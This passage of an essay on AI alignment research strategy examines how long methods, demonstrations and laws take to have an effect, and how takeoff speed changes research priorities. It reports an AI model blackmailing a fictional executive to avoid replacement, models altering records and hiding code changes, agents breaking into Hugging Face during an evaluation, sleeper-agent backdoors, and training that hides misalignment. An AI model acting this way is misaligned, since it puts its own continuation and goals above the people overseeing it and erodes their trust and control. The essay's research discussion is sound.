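The programmes' effect is harder to estimate. According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that several organisations publish inconsistent figures for how their fellows do, and that nobody has measured what the fellows would have done otherwise. The best available clue comes from MATS's 2023–24 cohort. When asked, 37% expected that they would be doing alignment research without the programme, about a third of them with a mentor. Alumni also credit MATS with a stronger CV nearly as often as with better skills (30 and 32 mentions), but a stronger CV may only decide which of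 two good candidates gets a job.

AI may reduce the need for junior researchers before it fully automates research. The employers MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers already get more from AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors tend to accept. If the employers are right, a newcomer should spend more of 2027 learning to choose experiments and less learning to run them quickly, because AI systems may run experiments for him by 2029. Nobody has systematically checked whether the predictions in the previous edition of the MATS report came true.

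Mid-career recruits avoid much of this problem because they arrive with judgement that took years to acquire. At AI companies, the people who build safety methods into products need senior engineering skills and usually come from the companies' own engineering teams. There is a precedent for training people who are already influential. Henry Manne, a law professor who promoted the economic analysis of law, ran economics courses for sitting American judges, so he did not have to wait for his students to become judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. But Manne was teaching a few well-established ideas, and a few weeks may be too short to learn to do alignment research. The MATS interviews also cover only what employers say they want, not how mid-career recruits perform.

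## How long techniques and theories take to reach frontier models

Even after a researcher has the skills she needs, her results take time to have an effect. Technical results usually have to reach a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Someone has to find the idea, someone has to make it work on a large model, and a developer has to adopt it. Any of these stages can take a few months or many years.

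### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that came closer to a described goal. One neural network learned to predict their choices by scoring each clip. If two clips score *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*). A second network learned to act so as to raise the predicted score. Up to five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks. About one hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to specify with a hand-written scoring rule.

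The idea of learning from human feedback was already several years old. Christiano and colleagues cite experiments with live human feedback from 2009 and a 2012 method that took the same basic approach as theirs. They describe scaling up this approach as their key contribution. The continuous tasks in the 2012 work had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), while Christiano and colleagues' robots had dozens. Part of the delay was spent waiting for deep reinforcement learning, which first succeeded on Atari games in about 2013.

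Getting the method to work on language models took longer than its inventors expected. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, built a prototype in mid-2017 with an older type of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, and later judged that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed the first project in 2019, after building much of the software it needed. After follow-up work, the method seemed ready for use in a product.

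OpenAI gave customers an early version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, in January 2021. It made InstructGPT the default a year later and announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The paper that describes the model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), came out in March 2022, fourteen months after customers first had access, so the lag measured from that paper is negative. Measured from the 2017 paper, the lag was three years and seven months to first use and another year to default use.

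Adoption was fairly easy because customers liked the result. OpenAI's human raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, and Fortune (2022) reported that customers who tested InstructGPT also liked it much better. The main obstacle was that the training made the model worse at some academic tests, which OpenAI calls an alignment tax. OpenAI reduced the tax by mixing in a little of GPT-3's original training data, and noted that developers are less likely to adopt a method that makes their models worse at things people care about. A method that only prevents a rare disaster might meet more resistance, because customers would seldom notice it working.

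### Written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) replaces some of the human feedback with a short list of written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. An AI system then compares pairs of answers, as the contractors did for RLHF, and its choices train the model further. Anthropic needed no human labels for harmful answers.

Anthropic released its assistant Claude on 14 March 2023, after several months of private testing (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). In May, *Claude's Constitution* confirmed that Anthropic had trained Claude with the new method. The public release came only three months after the paper.

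That figure covers only adoption. The idea already worked on a large model when the paper appeared, and its inventors worked for the company that used it. They also built on an existing technique, learning from comparisons. The lag was almost six years if measured from the 2017 paper on human preferences. One aim of *Constitutional AI* was to shorten later lags by letting developers rewrite a principle without collecting new human labels.

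Anthropic kept changing the method after adopting it. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that keeps most of the original principles, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic revises Claude's Constitution with 80 new pages of AI ethics* (2026). The new document explains the reasons behind the principles, because Anthropic now believes a model needs to understand those reasons to behave well in unfamiliar situations. It is also more central to training. An early, imperfect method can therefore become more valuable after release if a developer keeps working on it.

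These two cases probably understate the usual lag, because both methods succeeded, improved a product, and came from people at AI companies. A university researcher might first have to persuade a company to try her method. Nobody seems to keep a comparable record of methods that worked in a paper and then went unused.

### Ideas that stay theoretical for longer

Christiano saw RLHF as a step towards methods such as amplification, in which a person judges an AI system's work with help from other AI systems, and the better judgements train a stronger system. He hoped to have a prototype by about the end of 2018. But amplification also requires a model to learn from scarce and expensive judgements, so his team had to make RLHF work first. In 2021, about three years later than Christiano had planned, OpenAI researchers published a simple version that tested one part of amplification. A model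 summarised sections of a book and then summarised the summaries, so that people could judge the result without reading the whole book.

Work on defining agency, a part of agent foundations, has produced less that developers can use. A good definition might help researchers tell whether a model has goals of its own. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade, but no major developer has announced that it trains or tests its models against such a definition. Even if theorists agreed on one, someone would still have to work out how to measure agency inside a neural network with billions of parameters, then persuade a company to act on the measurement. It is hard to estimate how long those steps would take while the definition is unfinished.

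### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of research steps that must be done one after another, however many people are available. Suppose a theory needs ten results, each of which takes six months and builds on the one before. A researcher who starts in January 2027 finishes in January 2032. Ninety-nine colleagues wouldn't help her finish sooner, because nobody can begin a result until the previous one is complete.

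Extra people can still help if steps sometimes fail. Suppose each six-month attempt has a 50% chance of success. A researcher working alone would need two attempts per step on average, so a ten-step theory would take about ten years. If ten people independently attempted each step, at least one would almost always succeed the first time, and the theory would take about five years. Adding more people would save almost no time.

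Better tools can reduce the number of rounds of work a project needs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Engineers have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds, and hiring more engineers does not remove the rounds. An accurate simulator might, because it would let them test many changes at once. AI systems may shorten research lags in a similar way.

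Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on agent foundations, argued in 2022 that serial work is the main bottleneck in alignment. In his hypothetical example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of those years in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If advanced AI is 26 years away and somebody brings it forward by two years, the field can't finish the 25-year pieces in time, even if that person's work also completes all 900 shareable years. Soares was addressing researchers who excuse work that speeds up AI because it also helps alignment a little.

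Soares thinks observing how current models behave is easy to divide among many people, but developing the right concepts is not. His examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts this premise and asks other researchers for ways around it. The premise is open to doubt, because the examples come from physics and mathematics, and engineering is usually easier to divide. It is also hard to know in advance which steps are serial, and finding out may require many people to try different approaches. Soares's numbers are illustrative, so they show how a serial bottleneck would work but are not evidence that alignment has one.

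RLHF was mostly engineering, but some of the work still had to be done in sequence. The 2017 paper led to the first language-model project, then a refined version, then the product, each building on the last. These three stages took 43 months, or about 14 months each.

The table applies Ord's and Greenblatt's five-year forecasts to such lags, again assuming a constant hazard rate. The last row adds the ten-step theory's five years to the 43 months RLHF took to reach a product, on the guess that a finished theory would take just as long to reach one.

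| Work | Assumed lag | Value kept, Ord | Value kept, Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method that a developer is ready to adopt | 3 months | 99% | 97% |
| Method shown to work outside language models | 3 years 7 months | 85% | 61% |
| Theory with ten serial steps | 8 years 7 months | 68% | 30% |

The theory would have to be worth about 1.5 times as much as the ready method on Ord's forecast, and more than three times as much on Greenblatt's. The multiple would be much higher on the AI Futures Project's November forecast. But the calculation gives an unfinished theory no value, which Vladimir_Nesov would dispute.

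### What is ready now

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote a safety plan for a hypothetical AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027. The company promises to follow the plan but refuses to delay by more than three months. Hobbhahn assumed that alignment research would make no major breakthrough in the meantime, so the plan had to rely on roughly the tools that already existed. Its minimum aim was to ensure that the first AI able to speed up alignment research considerably was not secretly working against its developers and was not stolen.

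His first tier, the most urgent work, included keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring what models do, testing them for dangerous abilities, studying how they might deceive their developers, and protecting the company's computers. The second tier included better training methods and basic research, including interpretability. He wanted basic research to continue, but thought that solving the fundamentals first was too risky if AGI might be two or three years away.

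Even the first tier was not ready to deploy. Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitoring work. The idea was easy, but developers still needed good test data and had to adjust their systems to catch bad behaviour without too many false alarms. Those tasks belong to the scaling stage, so a researcher who cares about short timelines might do more good by finishing a known method than by inventing another.

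His treatment of security shows why some slow work should start early even when time is short. Certain protections become essential only when a company automates its own research, but they may take years to build, so a company that waits until then to start will not have them when it needs them. Forethought's preference for "shovel-ready" techniques on short timelines could mislead a company into postponing this work because no technique is ready.

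Hobbhahn called the plan a low-effort first attempt, and other researchers found problems with it. It assumes that governments will not act in time, so it leaves out most work aimed at lawmakers. He wrote that a plan missing any part of the first tier would very likely end in catastrophe, but when a critic called this too strong, he explained that he meant the risk would be unacceptably high. The ranking therefore shows which work he thought most urgent and does not establish that every item is necessary.

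### Whether timelines should change the choice

johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, argued that researchers should usually ignore timelines when they choose what to work on. He estimated that a competent team could implement, test and deploy the best available alignment idea in about 18 months, and probably in less than six. If takeoff is further away than that, he thought, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, because today's ideas are not good enough. It makes little difference to this advice whether AI arrives in 10 years or 100. He did not equate deeper understanding with theory, since experiments might be the best way to get it.

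He made an exception for a real chance of takeoff within about 18 months. He set the threshold at roughly five years for decisions about training people.

He bases his 18-month estimate on how long complicated software projects usually take. Claude's first release fits that estimate, but RLHF took more than twice that long after its 2017 demonstration. He says that when a competent team takes longer, it has usually run into an unsolved research problem, which probably describes Christiano's failed prototype. But planners may not see such delays coming, since Christiano himself expected to finish within about a year. If the lag may be three or four years, timelines matter over a longer period than 18 months. In the comments, johnswentworth accepted the general point and said that a five-year lag would make him care about the chance of takeoff within about five years.

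His exception also applies more widely now than in 2022, when he noted that most forecasters were very confident that takeoff was more than 18 months away. For a researcher who starts in January 2027, those 18 months end in mid-2028. AI that beats top experts is a serious possibility by then under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, and even Ord's much broader distribution does not rule out transformative AI that soon. A researcher can therefore agree with the 2022 argument and still conclude that timelines should affect her choice today.

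In the comments on the post, Daniel Paleka argued that the timeline is evidence about what the first dangerous models will look like. If they arrive soon, they will probably resemble current models. If they arrive in 20 years, they may use a different design, and methods for interpreting today's models might fail on them completely. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but said researchers should study that question directly. This works only if researchers can predict designs without first predicting dates. Adam Jermyn pointed out that the timeline can also affect the design. If the world could no longer make computer chips, AI would take longer to arrive, which would give people time to invent new designs.

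The commenter jacob_cannell compared AI to aviation. Scientists had worked out basic aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers began to experiment, so a new theorist could have had little influence by then. He argued that if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the important early theory already exists, and someone who needs five years to produce results should not start now; if it is less than five years away, that person should become more of an engineer. The comparison is more convincing for AI capabilities than for alignment. Soares thinks the basic theory of alignment is still missing. If he is right, theory begun this late would still be needed, though it would be unlikely to arrive in time.

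Another commenter, sudo, said that some research, such as defining agency, becomes useful only after a long period of work. johnswentworth disagreed. He expects the most useful theory to solve problems that hold up many approaches at once, so that each advance helps someone fairly soon. His own work on abstraction, the way minds summarise a complicated world, began with agent foundations but might help people who build interpretability tools. If he is right, a theorist can reduce the risk of a long project, such as the ten-step theory, by choosing problems whose partial answers other researchers can use at each step.

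The same commenter suggested that a short timeline is a reason to shorten the 18 months. Funders could pay engineers to fit the best current idea into the models that companies sell. This work could decide whether any method is in place when it matters if the timeline is short, but it might be wasted on a long timeline because better ideas would replace it. Our researcher could do this work if she is a strong engineer and a company gives her enough access to its training process.

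## How long demonstrations take to reach developers and lawmakers

A demonstration can change a decision without becoming part of a model, so it avoids most of the delays that slow a new training method, but it still has to reach someone who can act on it. An AI company can change its training within months, or stop a training run within weeks. A legislature usually needs a year or more to pass a law, and then gives companies more time to comply. If our researcher builds a demonstration, her payoff lag depends largely on whom she hopes to persuade.

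### From a blackmail test to Congress and to a new model

In May 2025 Anthropic published a test in which its new model, Claude Opus 4, worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to expose him. A month later Anthropic reported similar results for other companies' models. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

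On 25 June, two days after Fortune's report, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark appeared before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he described the test and asked for more federal capacity to test AI models. According to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Representative Dunn had read about the experiment in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, and suggested that Congress look harder at Chinese models.

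The test therefore took about a month to reach Congress, and the transcript shows how it got there. Nothing in the transcript connects it to a federal decision. Clark also used the test to argue for beating China, which is probably not the lesson most alignment researchers would have chosen. He sent the committee his *Questions for the Record* (2025), written answers to members' further questions, on 10 September, eleven weeks after the hearing.

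Anthropic's own response took about five months. Its *Teaching Claude why* says that problems with the Claude 4 models, including this one, led the company to change its safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, never resorted to blackmail in the test, and Anthropic reported in May 2026 that no later Claude model had either. The cause is clear because Anthropic has explained it. But Anthropic's staff had designed the test and run it on their own model, so they didn't need a publication to learn about the problem. An outside researcher would first have to get the company's attention.

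### From a biology test to a California law

In April 2025 OpenAI published safety results for two new models, o3 and o4-mini, and warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On 17 June, a group of experts advising California's governor published its final report on frontier AI. According to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the experts quoted OpenAI's warning as evidence that the risk had grown since their March draft. OpenAI's results came from routine safety tests rather than an experiment designed to persuade anyone, but the case shows that a result can enter an official report in about two months if the report is still in draft.

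A law followed quickly. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September. It's much less clear that OpenAI's tests affected the law. Newsom had asked for the report a year earlier, after vetoing a stricter bill by Wiener, and the experts had published their draft before the test results came out.

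SB 53 covers AI systems that commit extortion without meaningful human oversight, but this is not clear evidence that the blackmail test influenced that bill too. The bill lists extortion alongside theft and other crimes, so the drafters could have taken it from criminal law.

Lawmakers also weakened the bill. In July the committee proposed annual independent audits, starting in 2030 so that there would be enough auditors. By September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. Evidence can help get a bill written but have little influence on what the final version requires.

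### When laws begin to bind

Illinois passed an audit requirement, SB 315, the following year. Both chambers approved it in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The two earlier state laws, in California and New York, do not require an independent annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), about 19 months after the legislature voted. Several of the AI Futures Project's November extrapolations put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher before the audit duties start.

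The European Union took longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and those rules began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. Still, having a bill under discussion when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 probably saved time.

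In the invented example, lawmakers can no longer pass AI legislation after mid-2028. If a bill takes a year, as it did in California between the veto and the new law, our researcher needs her evidence ready by mid-2027. She would have about six months to build the demonstration, instead of the two years she had planned.

### Incidents are faster, but nobody can plan one

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. About five weeks after the attack, on 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes its response. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the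 latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. It told reporters that the new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So the attack clearly contributed to the pause, but we can't tell whether it would have been enough on its own.

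Congress also moves faster after an incident than after a demonstration. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its tools to automate much of an espionage campaign. By 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) had asked Anthropic to testify on 17 December. The blackmail test, by contrast, came up at a hearing on a different subject.

| Evidence | Response | Time taken | Is the cause documented? |
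|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test, May 2025 | Question at a House hearing, June 2025 | 1 month | Yes |
| Blackmail test, May 2025 | Claude model that passes the test, October 2025 | 5 months | Yes, by Anthropic |
| Biology tests, April 2025 | California expert report, June 2025 | 2 months | Yes, for the quotation |
| Biology tests, April 2025 | SB 53 signed, September 2025 | 5 months | No, only assumed |
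| Espionage report, November 2025 (incident) | Request to testify at a House hearing, November 2025 | Under a month | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 (incident) | OpenAI announces its pause, August 2026 | 5 weeks | Partly |

The two incidents should not count as evidence of how well research demonstrations work. Nobody could dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as an artificial set-up, but Clark told Congress that the blackmail occurred only in an extreme experimental situation. SB 53 makes a similar distinction. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

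Researchers can't choose when an incident happens, and they shouldn't want one. Their work might still help a company or government respond better to one, though it would be hard to show afterwards how much it helped.

### Why demonstrations go out of date

New Claude models stopped resorting to blackmail in the test within about five months. Anyone who showed the test to a lawmaker in 2026 would have had to admit that Anthropic's latest models no longer did this. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described new failures in simulated workplaces, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

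A model can also pass an old test without becoming much safer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic first trained models on scenarios resembling the test. After this training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and some later models. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. They found that training on conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas worked better, even though these look nothing like the test.

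Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues could be sure that the models in their main experiments did not recognise the blackmail scenario, because Anthropic had trained the underlying models on text collected before it published the blackmail study. Newer models' training data may include descriptions of the scenario.

Demonstrations of the limits of testing may stay relevant longer. At the June 2025 hearing, Clark was still citing Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular word or phrase triggers bad behaviour. He said it would take one of his company's teams a month to check a single model for this. A better detection method would make that finding obsolete, but fixing one model would not.

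If our researcher's demonstration depends on how one model behaves, she should make it easy to rerun on each new model. A two-year study of the models available in January 2027 would probably describe products that nobody used by the time she finished.

A fast takeoff leaves even less time to respond to a demonstration. In the earlier hypothetical scenario, AI matches the best researchers in June 2032, and by October no human expert can follow its reasoning. If the most convincing demonstration can only be run on the June system, OpenAI's pause would fit into those four months, but Anthropic's five-month change to its training would not, and neither would any of the laws described above.

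The alternative is to show lawmakers weaker evidence from weaker models, which critics can then call inadequate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an annual review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that rules based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence may make it too late to reduce the risk if AI improves suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that managing a loss of control could require substantial preparation.

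### The argument for buying time

Some researchers think slowing AI development is worth more than most alignment research. The best-known argument for this is *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, a 2022 forum post by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez. They recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from their estimate of about 20%. This work would include tests that might persuade a company to delay a model, papers that test theoretical worries experimentally, and conversations with people at AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since moved towards policy and public communication.

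A toy calculation shows the appeal. Suppose a researcher has *n* years left before the cut-off date, and the field has *p* researchers who are all equally productive. If she does alignment research, she adds *n* researcher-years. If she instead delays the cut-off by *m* years, everyone gets that extra time, so she adds *m* × *p*. Buying time wins if

*m* × *p* > *n*.

With two years of work and the 600 technical staff estimated for 2025, a researcher would need to delay the cut-off by only 2/600 of a year, or about 29 hours.

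Larsen and colleagues also argue that time gained near the end is worth more than time now, because the field will be larger and better informed, and researchers will know what kind of system they have to align. They think a year of research with AI assistants could be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. Extra time also helps with work that has to be done in sequence. Their rough estimate, more modest than the toy calculation, was that an hour spent buying time would yield between 1.5 and 5 quality-adjusted hours of alignment research.

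The weak point is *m*, because 29 hours is a long delay for one person to cause. One 2022 reply gave rough guesses of 30,000 people advancing AI and 300 working on alignment. If those 30,000 people together produce a year of progress each year, persuading one of them to stop for a year delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year. That delay gives the 300 alignment researchers a hundredth of a researcher-year in total, so she would have to persuade about 100 developers to stop for a year to match one year of her own research.

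If OpenAI's two-week pause really moved the cut-off date by two weeks, it would give 600 researchers about 23 researcher-years. A project that took two researcher-years would need about a 9% chance of causing such a pause to gain as much research time as it used. The required chance is probably much higher, because other companies kept working and OpenAI may have made up some of the lost time.

Larsen thinks the strongest objection is that slowing the most careful companies could let a less careful one take the lead. In 2022 he and his co-authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. That lead would cover a short pause, but perhaps not a year-long one unless others slowed down too.

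habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, also objected. He thought warnings about powerful AI often make people want to help build it, so they can have a say in how it is used. He also expected vague concern about safety to produce bad rules, and worried that campaigners would be tempted to exaggerate. He still counted buying time among the best options for himself, and mainly feared what would happen if thousands of inexperienced people tried it. Another commenter thought the useful projects were best done from inside AI companies' safety and governance teams. The Anthropic and OpenAI examples fit that view, since both companies acted on what they had learned from their own systems.

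In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared governments' slow response to AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. That September he called for a slowdown that would give the world an extra year or two. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

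It is unclear whether governments could act in time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. A commenter replied that no existing law allows this and that Congress would take too long to pass one. The record in California, Illinois and Europe supports the commenter's point that passing new laws is slow. Companies could act sooner by agreeing to slow down, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

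A slowdown of a year or two would also change which research is worth doing. If it moved Greenblatt's whole forecast back by one year, Ord's five-year book would keep about 59% of its value, up from 50%. A two-year delay would raise that to about 69%. A training method that takes three months to reach developers would gain very little, because it already keeps nearly all its value.

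## What a fast or slow takeoff changes

A deliberate slowdown could lengthen takeoff, but takeoff could also be slow without one. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* reports Tom Davidson's estimate of the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. That is enough time for one fellowship at the short end and two consecutive American doctorates at the long end.

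A longer takeoff gives people more warning of the danger, lets companies and governments put more effort into the problem, and leaves more time to act on what they learn. All three change the value of research done beforehand.

### Warning, effort and time to react

Forethought expects that in a slow takeoff, institutions will see a problem some time before they need the solution. In the earlier hypothetical scenario, people have five years to study systems at least as good as the best human researchers if takeoff is slow, and four months if it is fast.

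More time does not guarantee a clear warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation, and this can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. The public may also not see the most capable systems. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more of the AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Gradual progress can also make people complacent, since every new model that causes no disaster makes the next one seem safer.

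How much people outside the field contribute depends on how much warning they get. If AI automates AI research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects that the US government will not yet have made major investments in safety research and that no binding international agreement will exist. A slow takeoff would allow time for both while they could still help.

Time to react matters because many defences involve slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. A common safety plan is to have a weaker model that developers trust monitor a stronger one. This also works less well in a fast takeoff if each new model is much stronger than the last.

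### Who does the research

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that takeoff speed also determines who works on alignment. He asked whether AI would already be a very big deal just before AGI arrived.

In a fast takeoff, the risk of AI takeover would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so few newcomers would have a reason to work on it. People who already worried about catastrophe should then expect to do most of the alignment research themselves. As in any other research field, they would have a technical problem that nobody else was likely to solve.

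In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems would show many of the same faults as stronger ones while in use throughout the economy. Companies would need those systems to work, so they would assign many researchers to fix the faults, and most of those researchers would not be thinking about catastrophe. Shlegeris described early researchers as being in a weird collaboration across time with these later ones, who he feared would not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Early researchers should therefore work on the parts of the problem they expect later researchers to neglect, which requires guessing what will be obvious, to whom, and when.

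He applied this to amplification and to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He had come to think companies would use simple versions of both anyway, because a company with a good question-answering model will naturally use it to check the next one. In his view, the inventors' contribution was a careful study of how far such methods could go. Later the same year, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, in which an AI system does much of the judging. This fits his prediction but is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic's founders were already worried about catastrophe.

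One commenter on the post doubted that a slow takeoff would make the danger obvious, arguing that companies fix the faults customers notice, but faults that nobody notices or traces back to the product survive. The commenter's example was Facebook, which changed what its news feed optimised after users disliked the version optimised for clicks. Shlegeris answered that people would notice slight misalignment in systems they used every day, and that small AI catastrophes would also persuade them of the danger.

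Events since then give each view some support. OpenAI halted training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a visible incident did change a company's behaviour. But Anthropic's first attempt to train away blackmail mostly improved the model's results on the test and left related misbehaviour in place. Industry will probably do a lot of alignment work, but unevenly, with the largest gaps where customers are satisfied despite a model's failures.

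Another commenter pointed out that even a slow takeoff may be too short, because if it lasts *N* years and the necessary research takes *N* + 1, the research is late. Every developer with a supercomputer would also have to understand and apply the results. That could be slow, since scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. A third commenter compared industry's fixes to 1,001 separate patches on a self-driving car, which would teach its engineers little about making a different kind of AI safe.

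### What this means for the four projects

Of our researcher's projects, Shlegeris's argument affects the training method most. In a fast takeoff, she should choose whatever method she thinks the first dangerous systems will need, because few others will work on it. In a slow one, she should avoid methods that companies would develop without her, such as the one mentioned earlier for stopping coding assistants from cheating. She would do better to work on detecting models that behave well only while someone is watching.

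If she expects a fast takeoff, she has to run her demonstration on weaker models, which provide less convincing evidence. In a slow takeoff, real incidents would help persuade people, so her demonstration would add most if it showed a failure that doesn't appear in ordinary use.

For mentoring to help in a fast takeoff, it has to produce researchers before the takeoff starts. The existing field would do most of the work, so each additional researcher could matter a lot. In a slow takeoff, some trainees could finish training during it, but they would join a much larger workforce. The most useful might be those who could join a company or government and direct other people's effort towards the neglected problems.

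Theory gains the most time from a slow takeoff. The ten-step theory from the earlier example needs five years of consecutive work, and the slow scenario provides five extra years. Researchers could also test each step on systems more like the ones they worry about. However, some theoretical results are worth much more if they come early. If someone proved that no system built with current methods could be safe, companies would have a better chance of changing course before takeoff than during it.

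### Why long timelines and slow takeoff tend to go together

AI could speed up its own development through three feedback loops. In the software loop, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes as the classic case, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI. A company can run the improved system immediately on chips it already owns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says the loop could be so fast because it isn't limited by manufacturing. In the other two loops, AI improves chip designs or expands chip production, so someone has to manufacture the new chips or build the factories.

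AI will probably automate software research first, because the work is digital and results are often easy to check. If the software loop is strong enough by itself, a fast takeoff begins soon after. Otherwise, takeoff has to wait for the chip loops, which start later and run more slowly. A long wait before takeoff therefore makes it more likely that the chip loops will drive it.

AI timelines and takeoff speed are only loosely connected, because it is uncertain both when AI will automate software research and whether software progress will then keep accelerating. Takeoff would be slow even on a short timeline if automation came early but progress didn't keep accelerating, and it would be fast even on a long timeline if automation came late and progress did.

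### How strong the software loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when acceleration would sustain itself without any growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition, in simplified notation, is

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency (getting the same capability from less computing power) that 1% more research effort eventually brings. The term *u* is how much each additional point of AI capability raises research effort, and *c* converts efficiency into capability points. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimated from past data that *r* is about 1 and *c* about 6.5.

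With those values, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points of capability. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 1%, which eventually brings another 1% gain in efficiency. So 15% per point is the threshold at which the loop sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points by which Claude models had improved since early 2025, this gives about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since staff were rating themselves. A fourfold gain in staff productivity would also raise total research output less than fourfold, because research needs computing power as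 well. But they believe the figure is rising.

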